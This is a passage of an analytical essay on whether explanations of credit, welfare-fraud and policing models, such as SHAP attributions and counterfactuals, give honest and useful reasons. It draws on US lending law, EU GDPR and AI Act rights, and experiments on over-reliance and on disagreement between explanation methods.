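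One analyst said an explanation that would make sense to them is that an area might be unimportant because its residents can't afford watches, so nobody burgles them. This is easy to pass on to a patrol, but it is a theory about why burglaries happen, and the model had only found patterns in past offences. If analysts have to translate the statistics into stories like this, patrol officers won't know which parts came from the model. Beer and colleagues mention a study of the Dutch police in which intelligence officers, whose job was to interpret predictions for others, eventually replaced the predictions with their own.

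Explanations can also show people the uncertainty in a prediction. When the research unit sends out only a list of areas, it takes responsibility for the uncertainty behind the list. An analyst who can see the factors sees how weak some of them are. This helps the analyst check the prediction, but it may make their job harder, because someone still has to decide where to send the patrol.

The study is small, and its explanations may not have described the police's model accurately. The researchers had no access to that model, so they trained a substitute on its past outputs, using only ten of its 120 inputs. In some regions the substitute found only a quarter of the areas that the original had marked as risky. The analysts would probably struggle with statistical language with the real model too, but they might not have the same trouble with particular answers.

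### Welfare recipients in Rotterdam

An explanation is of no use to people who don't know that a model has affected them. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines documents about a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for fraud checks. In 2019, the model led to 22% of the city's fraud investigations. The city did not tell recipients when the model had picked them, and the documents leave it unclear whether the investigators knew. Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021.

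Buszydlik and colleagues identified five things that could go wrong and considered whether even ideal explanations would have helped. They concluded that explanations could reasonably have reduced only two of these problems, by helping staff interpret the model's results better and by making it easier for recipients to complain. Explanations could not have made the city tell people about the model, fixed poor data, or stopped the city from investigating the same people repeatedly.

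Even the two possible benefits are uncertain. A recipient who learned that missed appointments raised her score could start attending them. But the model had 315 inputs, and one method the researchers considered for finding changes that would give a different result produced lists of as many as 70 inputs to change. Recipients also depend on the payments for basic needs, which discourages them from complaining however good the explanation is. The city had not offered explanations, so the researchers could only reason about what they might have achieved.

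### Refusal letters in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" (quoted in WBK Firm's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*).

The CFPB concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It added in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders can't pick a reason from the checklist on its sample form if that reason doesn't accurately describe why they refused.

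The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) page *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The official notice is the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the bureau withdrew 67 documents while it reviewed its guidance, and the withdrawal was not necessarily final. NCLC points out that the bureau didn't dispute the content of any of these documents in the notice.

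The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it survives without the circulars. The bureau made large changes to Regulation B in April 2026, which took effect on 21 July according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The main changes listed in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, discouraging applicants, and special credit programmes, and none removes the duty to give reasons. But lenders have lost official advice on how to meet that duty when they use a complex model.

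A list of attributions would not by itself meet a lender's duty to give reasons for a refusal, but the lender can use one to write reasons that do. It has to pick out the main factors and describe them in words the applicant can recognise, such as "recent default" rather than the name of a database column. If a loan officer refused the application because of something he read in the file, the model's attributions are the wrong source for the reasons. Even when the model decided, the lender has some leeway in choosing which factors to call the main ones.

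Outsiders will find it harder to check the reasons lenders give across many applicants. A 2023 rule would have made lenders report why they refused loans to small businesses, but the CFPB dropped that requirement in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026). Refused applicants can still see their own letters, but they can't tell from one letter whether a lender gives everyone the same stock reason.

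A specific and accurate reason for denying credit can also leave out something important. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant who reads "length of employment" in her denial letter can't tell whether that factor is such a proxy.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

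The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Buszydlik and colleagues cite Articles 13, 14 and 15 as the legal basis for the transparency that Rotterdam's welfare recipients needed. A refused borrower would use Article 15, which lets her ask for the information after the decision.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on what explanation a customer is owed for an automated credit check in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the check. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed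 description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

A bare list of attributions probably falls short of that standard. The applicant can't reliably work out from it what would have happened if her data had been different, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies. The Court did not rule on SHAP, so a bank might persuade a judge that a well-explained list is enough. The bank would be safer running the model again with altered data and telling the applicant the results.

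The right covers only fully automated decisions, but a bank can't always avoid it by having an officer sign the refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which people play a larger part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, but not those that detect financial fraud. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already gives them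 that right.

Attributions alone would not meet this duty, because they explain the score but not the rest of the decision. For example, a bank would also have to tell the applicant that it refuses loans above a certain score, and whether the officer could make an exception. The attributions could help explain the "main elements" of the decision if the score largely determined it.

The AI Act originally made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from them but depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so a court may have to decide whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

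### A declined loan, from score to letter

The credit applicant from the earlier examples has a low income and a recent default, and her bank refuses everyone whose predicted risk is above 0.40. If the officer follows the score, her case goes through four stages before she learns why she was refused.

| Stage | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.70 | Which facts produced it, and whether they are correct |
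| Attribution | Default 0.35, income 0.15, measured from a baseline of 0.20 | The bank's limit, and how the score would change if either fact were different |
| Reason codes | "Recent default", "Income" | The size of each contribution, and the baseline |
| Letter | "We refused your application because of a recent default and your income." | The score, and the officer's part in the decision |

The attribution shows the officer that the default counted more than twice as much as income, which the score alone didn't show. The reason codes then leave out the numbers, so the two factors look equally important. The applicant can't tell from the letter whether she was just over the limit or far above it, or whether anyone at the bank looked at her file.

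These losses don't matter if the default belongs to someone else, because the words "recent default" are enough for her to see the mistake and object.

If both facts are correct, the letter could mislead her about what to do next. The earlier figures showed that she would get the loan without the default, but not if only her income were higher. She might reasonably spend a year looking for better-paid work, apply again while the default is still on her record, and be refused again. The bank could prevent this by adding that she would probably have got the loan without the default, whatever her income. The EU Court suggested this kind of information, but the bank would have to get it from the model, because neither the bars nor the reason codes contain it.

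The manager who reviews the file is better able to check the decision than the applicant, because he can look at the score, the chart and the limit together. But he could make the same mistake about income, since it has a visible bar in the chart. If the file holds only the reason codes, he can confirm that the default and the low income are in her record, but not that they were enough for a refusal.

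The applicant's next step also depends on where the bank found the default. PYMNTS notes that a refused borrower's rights similarly vary with how the lender got her rental records. If the bank got the record from a credit agency, American law requires the bank to name the agency, and she can dispute the record there. If the default comes from the bank's own files, she has to dispute it with the bank.

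## Whether the reasons given are the reasons that decided the case

A loan officer refuses an applicant and writes "recent default" in the file. A reader could take this to mean that the default raised the model's score, that it led the officer to refuse, or that it made refusal the right decision. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

| Question | How to find out | When "recent default" is the wrong answer |
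|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this score? | Run the model with the default and without it | The score came mostly from her low income |
| Why did the officer refuse? | Find out what he would have done without the default | He distrusts people in her line of work |
| Was the refusal right? | Check the credit record, the bank's policy and its repayment figures | The default belongs to someone else |

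An attribution can only help explain the model's score. It therefore explains a decision most accurately when the officer contributed least to it, for example by refusing everyone whose score is above the limit.

### The argument for "justifiable AI"

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that a borrower who is refused a loan needs to know why the decision was right, which a technical account of her score doesn't explain. He says explanation methods were developed to meet developers' needs, and consumers can do little with the raw output. In earlier research, lawyers who saw LIME, SHAP and heatmap explanations were unsure how to interpret them. A bank that sends a customer this material complies with the law only formally, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

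Górski compares the bank to a court. We expect a judge to set out the facts and the law and argue from them to the result, not to record her mood or which neurons fired. If she relied on an expert, she can't simply write that the expert decided. Likewise, he wants a bank that relies on a credit score to give the customer the facts, the legal and contractual terms that apply, and an argument the customer can dispute.

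He is right that a list of weights can't show that a refusal was correct. But a judge is a poor comparison for a bank. She normally has no stake in the result, she hears both sides, and a higher court can overturn her decision. The bank writes privately to one customer at a time and would like its letter to end the matter.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers the best reply to Górski in its discussion of American lenders' refusal letters. These letters are meant partly to discourage discrimination, which is hard unless the reasons describe factors the lender actually considered, as the CFPB commentary requires. Otherwise a lender could give "an innocuous reason" after refusing someone because of a protected characteristic.

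A justification can't fully replace an explanation, because whether a decision was right can depend on what produced it. For example, a loan officer might refuse an applicant because of her ethnicity when she also has a recent default, and the bank's policy allows refusal for a default. He can then write a sound justification based on the default and the policy, which hides the fact that the refusal was discriminatory.

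Górski could answer that a complete justification would also show that the bank treats everyone with a recent default the same way. But the bank would need evidence of how its model and officers behave to show that, and this is the kind of explanation he wants to move away from.

He also suggests that large language models could write the justifications from the case data and the output of explanation methods. Because these models sometimes produce false statements, he proposes supporting them with a layer of logical rules. The rules might stop the program from inventing a default, but it would be harder to stop it from citing a real default that had made no difference to the decision.

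### How many decisions have a plausible defence

In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) measured how often a dishonest decision maker could find respectable reasons. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, which show who reoffended within two years. Four simulated systems each labelled 1,235 of these people high-risk or low-risk. One used predictions from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, one ranked people by race, one used the actual reoffending records, and one assigned labels at random.

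For each label, the researchers searched the remaining records for a justification, which was a combination of at most two facts about the person, such as the charge or the number of earlier convictions. The facts could justify a high-risk label only if people who shared them had reoffended significantly more often than the whole group, and a low-risk label only if those people had reoffended significantly less often. The justifications could not mention race, sex or age.

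| How the system chose its labels | Labels with a usable justification |
|---|---|
| COMPAS predictions | 91.5% |
| Race | 88.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of who would reoffend | 91.7% |
| At random | 83.2% |

The researchers found a usable justification for either label for 846 of the 1,235 people (68.5%). For instance, a man's charge might place him in a group that often reoffends, while his lack of earlier convictions places him in one that seldom does. Searching so many combinations also turns up patterns due to chance, and a defendant who receives one justification can't tell how many combinations the system tried.

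If a defendant checked any of these justifications against past records, the records would confirm it. The justifications support the claim that a label was right, but they don't show what produced it. A law that required only a true and relevant reason would have accepted 88% of the labels based on race.

An auditor who sees every case has a better chance of detecting false reasons. The facts that justified one person's label often applied to people with the opposite label. On average, 67% of the people a justification fitted had the label it supported when the system used COMPAS, compared with 61% when it used race. That gap is too small to identify the racist system, because even an honest justification leaves things out to stay simple. The difference was much clearer when Zhou and Joachims imagined auditors writing their own justifications of up to three facts, which could include race.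 Allowing race raised the share of people with the supported label from 62% to 92% for the racist system, but only from 67% to 69% for the system that used COMPAS. Auditors can run this test with the records and decisions alone, without an explanation from the decision maker.

This was a simulation on one dataset, and no defendant or auditor read the justifications. The reasons were statistical statements about past cases, not feature attributions. A lender that must take its reasons from a model's attributions has fewer to choose from but still has some choice.

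### Which reason comes first

Even a simple model leaves room for choice. A bank might score applicants' risk by adding 10 points for each missed payment and 1 point for each percentage point of debt ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments. It would refuse anyone who scores above 26. An applicant with three missed payments and a debt ratio of 50% would score 80.

The bank can identify the main reasons for its decision about her by using either of the comparison groups in the official American commentary. For example, all applicants might average one missed payment and a debt ratio of 35, while those who were only just approved might average 0.5 missed payments and a debt ratio of 20.

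| | Points above all applicants | Points above approved applicants who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 | 10 × (3 − 0.5) = 25 |
| Debt ratio | 50 − 35 = 15 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Total | 35 | 55 |

Missed payments are the main reason in the first comparison, and debt is the main reason in the second. Both calculations are exact. Because the score is a sum of separate effects, these figures are also the SHAP values for the two baselines, so a more accurate explanation method wouldn't settle which reason is the main one. The bank could defend naming either factor first.

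Changing either factor alone would not reverse the refusal, since the applicant would score 50 with no missed payments and 30 with no debt. A letter could name both factors, but if the model had dozens of inputs, the letter would have to leave most of them out, and the ranking of the inputs would determine which ones she heard about.

The way the bank groups its inputs can also change which reason ranks first. Suppose it records missed card payments and missed mortgage payments separately. The applicant has missed two card payments and one mortgage payment, and the averages for all applicants are 0.6 and 0.4. Her 20 points for missed payments are now split into 14 for cards and 6 for the mortgage, so debt ranks first with 15, even though the bank is still comparing her with all applicants.

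*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes two problems in more complex models. First, the Shapley value of a group of inputs need not equal the sum of its members' values, so a lender can't just add them up. Second, a lender that compares applicants only with people who passed must still choose which of those people to use, and the Shapley rule gives no basis for choosing. According to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), American regulations require clear and well-supported reasons but don't prescribe how to derive them.

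### When a true reason doesn't help

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies several assumptions that must hold for a short list of reasons to be useful to the person who receives it. Lenders rarely defend these assumptions.

One assumption behind giving applicants reasons for a refusal is that they can change one factor without affecting the others. Someone whose refusal letter from a bank cites "income" may find a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment. If the model also counts length of employment, the bank may refuse her again, a risk she could not have learned about from the letter.

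Another assumption is that the lender's data show how to compare unlike factors. To say that an applicant falls further short on income than on length of employment, a lender needs to know how many dollars of income are equivalent to a year in a job. One lender's data might suggest $5,000 and another's $10,000, so the two could give the same person different main reasons. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for her to earn more or to stay in her job.

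The reasons also leave out the rest of her life. Changing jobs for better health insurance may make sense, even though a short time in the new job counts against her at the bank.

When lenders give an applicant reasons for a refusal, they assume that the model will stay the same while she acts on them, that increasing a favorable factor always helps, and that the only possible outcomes are approval and refusal. A retrained model may use different factors. A model might also prefer people with two to four years in a job to people with five or more, so an applicant who reads "length of employment" can't tell whether her time in the job was too short or too long. And since lenders also set interest rates, the changes that would get her a loan at a high rate may not be the ones that would get her a low rate.

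A lender could try to fix these problems by choosing the reasons that are easiest to act on. But the easiest factor to change may not be the one that mattered most. Barocas and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, might mention income when the refusal depended largely on race. They also point out that choosing what to disclose gives the lender a new kind of power. It could, for example, tell an applicant how to qualify for the interest rate that earns the lender the most.

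### When explanation methods disagree

The choice of method gives the lender still more freedom. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

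Participants counted it as disagreement when two methods picked different top factors, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Participants didn't mind that LIME and SHAP gave different numbers, because the two methods measure different things.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. On tabular data, the methods disagreed more on credit records, which had 20 inputs, than on criminal records, which had seven. But LIME and a common version of SHAP agreed on about 95% of the most important regions in photographs.

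Two attribution methods may list different features for the same decision and both be accurate. This becomes a problem when someone copies one list into a letter under the heading "reasons", because the applicant won't know that another standard method would have produced a different list.

In one study, researchers showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. Where the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. In 33% of their answers, they preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, often without referring to the explanation in front of them. In another 32%, they said one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23%, they said LIME and SHAP were better suited to tables of data.

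Choosing an explanation by intuition is the most worrying of these for anyone who later reads the file. If a data scientist discards the explanations that look odd, the one that remains will look sensible whatever the model did. A manager who sees only that explanation may take its plausibility as a sign that the model is sound.

Fourteen of the participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven of them used a personal rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve the disagreement. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The sample was small, and practice may have improved since the 2022 study. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. That would make it easier to choose between methods, but two methods can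 agree on a misleading answer.

### Explanations from an interested party

The data scientists had no obvious reason to prefer one explanation to another, but a bank that has refused a customer has one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast the two situations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A developer looking for faults, or a company building a diagnostic tool with doctors, wants the most informative explanation available, while a bank facing a customer who may claim discrimination wants one she can't contest.

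A bank can get an explanation that suits it without lying, because it can choose the explanation method, the settings and the baseline, and can choose between models that are about equally accurate. Bordt and colleagues show how much each choice matters. In a constructed example with two groups of people, calculating SHAP values against one group instead of both moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a case on which they agreed.

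Counterfactual explanations give the bank just as much choice over what to tell a customer. On a standard set of German credit records, each person had more than 100 different ones, and any of them could be a true statement about the model.

Explanations can also fail to show whether a model has learned anything. In one study, researchers trained one classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses, where it was 96% accurate, and another of the same type on random labels. They found it hard to tell the two apart from their SHAP explanations. Companies can even use explanations to hide discrimination. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a discriminatory model whose attributions look innocent.

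Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the bank's model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model herself, for instance by comparing its decisions for men and women on data she has chosen. The auditors' test that Zhou and Joachims simulated also supports this conclusion. But a refused applicant has only the letter, so she depends on someone else to test the model.

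### What a fixed record can prove

According to Bordt and colleagues, there is no single true reason for a complicated model's output. But once someone has chosen the model, the method and the baseline, each feature has only one correct SHAP value. The bank has leeway because it can make those choices after it knows what it wants to say.

A bank could give up that freedom by settling the method, the baseline, the grouping of inputs and the number of reasons before any applications arrive, and by storing the attribution with every score. If it had committed to comparing people with all applicants, it would have to tell the applicant with the 80-point score that missed payments came first, even if debt were easier to defend. As long as the bank kept the model and the reference data, a reviewer could repeat the calculation years later and check it against the letter.

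The bank could still pick a policy that tends to produce convenient reasons, but it could no longer tailor the reasons to one applicant, and a regulator could more easily examine one policy than thousands of letters. The record would show only how the model produced its score, not whether the officer relied on that score or whether the refusal was right.

The other defence of attributions is that people's reasons may be no truer without them. An officer who has never seen a chart can write "recent default" in a file for the same bad reasons as one who has. Zhou and Joachims note that a person can decide first and rationalise afterwards, and that this is hard to prove. Górski accepts that biases and intuitions can influence a judge without appearing in her written reasons. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

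The bank can run the model again without the default to see how the score changes, but it can't have the officer judge the same applicant again with no memory of the first time. A stored attribution might help a reviewer check his account. If he writes that he followed the score because of the default, and the default hardly affected the score, the reviewer can ask him about the discrepancy. This check doesn't work if he copied his reason from the attribution chart, because the two will always match.

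### Comparing the file with the decision

To find out how often recorded reasons are the real ones, researchers need to compare the reasons people give with separate evidence of which facts affected their decisions. The experiments with fraud analysts, job counsellors, investors and property experts did not make that comparison. Bauer and colleagues estimated what investors relied on but did not compare this with their stated reasons. Weerts and colleagues collected reasons but did not test which facts had affected anyone's answer.

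Nagendran and colleagues came closer to comparing the reasons people give with the reasons that decided the case in their study of intensive-care doctors, but calling an explanation useful is different from giving a reason for a prescription. Researchers in other fields may have made the full comparison.

A simple experiment could estimate how often the reason people give for a decision is the one that decided it. Researchers could give 100 loan officers a file with a recent default and another 100 the same file without it. Suppose 60 officers refuse the loan with the default and 50 refuse it without. If a default never makes anyone more lenient, it changed the outcome for about ten of the 60. If 45 of the 60 give the default as their main reason, at least about 35 of those 45 would probably have refused anyway.

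Those 35 officers may still have given their real reasons. One of them may have refused because of the default, and would have refused because of the low income if there had been no default. To find out what attributions add, the researchers could repeat the experiment, comparing officers who see only the score with officers who also see a chart. If more officers cited the default when they saw the chart, but refusals stayed at 60 and 50, the chart would have changed the reasons they gave but not their decisions.

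## What would make attributions more useful for deciding

When a chart changes the reasons officers write but not the decisions they make, the problem may be the attributions or how the bank displays them. A better display can fix only the second problem. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to tell the two apart, starting with the payoff from a decision.

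### What an explanation can be worth

Suppose the bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $1,500 when a borrower defaults. An applicant with risk *p* brings an expected profit of 1,000 − 2,500*p* dollars, which falls to zero at the bank's limit of 0.40. Four in five applicants have a risk of 0.075 and the rest 0.70, so the average is still 0.20.

An officer who knew only the average would do best to approve everyone, for an expected $500 per applicant. An ideal officer who also had each applicant's file and score would approve only the safer group and make $650. Knowing about individual applicants is therefore worth $150 each. In general, the best expected payoff from some information *I* is

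$$R(I) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid I]\bigr]$$

where *a* is the decision, *s* is whether the applicant would repay, and *u* is the payoff. The value of an explanation is the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it:

$$R(\text{file, score, explanation}) - R(\text{file, score})$$

This difference is zero for an attribution. Software calculates the chart from the file and the model, so two applicants with the same file and score get the same chart. The chart can't help an ideal officer tell them apart, so he still makes $650. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation that depends only on the inputs and the prediction. By the same reasoning, even the score adds nothing for an ideal officer who has all the model's inputs.

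Real officers are not ideal. Suppose one overlooks the default in half of the high-risk files, so he doubts the score and approves the loan. Each of those approvals loses an expected $750, which lowers his average to $575 per applicant. A chart that made him notice every default would be worth $75 per applicant to the bank, even though everything in it was already in the file.

The proof assumes that the officer has the model's inputs and knows how they relate to repayment. If the model uses account data that isn't on his screen, he can learn something new from a chart that includes it (though the bank could simply show him the data). If he has a poor sense of how much a default matters, the chart may be an easier guide than the file. He may also judge the score by checking whether the chart's longest bars belong to facts he would take seriously. Someone who knows nothing about borrowers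 or the model can't do this. Guo and colleagues point out that such a person needs direct information, such as how likely the prediction is to be correct.

This suggests checking how much an explanation could add before designing a chart. In the example, individual information is worth $150 and the officer already captures $75 of it, so the best possible explanation could add only $75. If officers already made $645, no chart could add more than $5.

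### Hotel reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues applied this check to two earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. On their own, people captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Adding a heatmap of influential words to the prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, adding similar reviews as examples raised it by 8 points, and adding a heatmap that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points.

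Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is deceptive. It may have made people read more carefully or follow the model more often, and following the model helps when it is better at the task than they are. The real heatmap's content could account for only its three-point lead over the random version, and given the uncertainty in the two estimates, the true lead could be zero. Without the random version, the whole 10 points would have looked like a success for attributions. The fraud analysts, by contrast, did not become significantly more accurate with either real or random explanations.

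In the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues' work on beer and book reviews, the effect of every type of explanation was between a loss of two points and a gain of one. The reanalysis suggests this was because people's own judgements already contained nearly all the useful information in the explanations. A small pilot study without explanations would have revealed this.

So attributions have a weak record partly because of the choice of task, and redesigning the chart won't fix that. But Guo and colleagues also find that most of the possible gain in the hotel task would have come from the reviews themselves, not the explanations. A display that helped people use the information in the case itself could therefore do better than the ones researchers have tried.

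### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is a maze. Finding out whether a maze has a way through can take a long search, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall.

Highlighted text can work the same way. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer from the highlight alone. If the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader can see which words are behind the answer but can't check it without reading to the end, where the reviewer calls the film terrible.

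Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

| | Beat both | Beat both, but perhaps not because of the explanation | Did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows checking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not allow checking | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, and they were classifying experiments whose results were already published. The five successes are one maze task and four question-answering tasks, none of which resembles deciding on a loan application. Still, the factory inspectors' results, which came later, fit the theory well.

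Guo and colleagues reject the claim as too strong. An explanation can be useful without confirming an answer, for instance if it gives the person reason to suspect that the model is unreliable on this kind of case, so that she relies more on her own knowledge. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Fok and Weld list Lai and Tan's hotel experiment as a failure because people with the AI did not beat the AI alone, while Guo and colleagues credit the same heatmap with 10 points because they compare it with showing people only the prediction. A bank that could let the model decide will care whether people with the AI beat the AI alone, but a bank that has to keep an officer in the process will care whether the heatmap helps the officer more than the prediction alone does.

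A loan officer can check whether the model's inputs are true, but not whether the applicant will repay. A useful attribution chart would therefore link the bar for "recent default" to the credit agency's record, including the name and date of birth.

Even explanations that always show whether an AI is right help only a little if the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine such explanations for an AI that picks the right label out of 1,000 only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. Both would know when to reject the AI's answer, but they would then have to solve the problem themselves.

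Fok and Weld also hold that an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters little for a single decision. A proof that the answer is right is useful even if the AI found the answer some other way. That may be true for deciding, but an officer who relies on an unfaithful explanation may make a better decision and then record in the file a false account of how the model reached its score.

### The cost of checking

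People may not check an answer even when they could. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one correct. The AI was right 80% of the time, and in a pilot people working alone were right 83.5% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall.

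The first study compared 170 people who saw only the AI's answer with 170 who also saw its route highlighted. The second added 170 people who got the route in words ("left, up, right, up"). In the fourth, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents per correct answer. The table shows the estimated reduction in over-reliance, measured in the units of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no difference.

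| Comparison | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of answer only, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route instead of answer only, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted route instead of answer only, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written route, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 50-cent bonus instead of one cent, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

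The highlighted route clearly helped only in the hard mazes, where it saved people a long search and made their answers more accurate. In easy mazes they could find the exit themselves, so the route saved them little. The written route contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and people who had it over-relied about as much as people with no explanation. This is good evidence that presentation matters, because only the format changed.

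In a small follow-up, the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In the last study, 76 people could spend part of their pay on an explanation. They spent more on routes in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more on highlighted routes than on written ones, so they seem to have known which explanations saved them work.

The mazes make explanations look more useful than they are, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. A SHAP chart for a wrong score looks like any other, and Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves say that SHAP gives only a rough understanding of a model's output and doesn't necessarily show whether a prediction is true.

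The same reasoning about costs applies to checking records. Suppose that one recorded default in 50 belongs to someone else, and that an applicant whose record should be clean has a risk of 0.20. Refusing her costs the bank an expected $500, so checking the default before a refusal is worth $10 on average. If the officer's time costs $1 a minute, the check is worth making when it takes less than ten minutes. A link to the agency's record might cut the check to a few seconds, while a phone call might take too long to be worthwhile. But the bank gets the $10, so the officer has no reason to make the effort if his targets are based only on the number of files he closes.

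### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in their experiment with pictures of meals: choosing first, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking for the suggestion. The AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals and suggested replacing a different one. The results for identifying the right ingredient to remove were:

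| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but people were still much worse at catching the AI's mistakes than those who had never seen its suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If it rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but only one point overall, it must have fallen by roughly five points on the rest. Forced reflection replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance, which is an improvement only where following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

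The three versions did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that deciding first works better than a short delay. Participants rated the systems that forced reflection as more complex. They also tended to trust and like a system less if people using it did better when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that chose its display by staff preference could easily pick the wrong one.

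The benefit was also uneven. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who said they enjoy difficult thinking, and from 50% to 37% among the others, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The first group also liked the new designs less than the ordinary one.

No group saw the suggestion without an explanation, so the explanations may not have contributed to this result. Deciding first may make a bank's officers defend what they have written, but it also leaves a record that is useful for audits even if accuracy stays the same.

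### Evidence for and against each option

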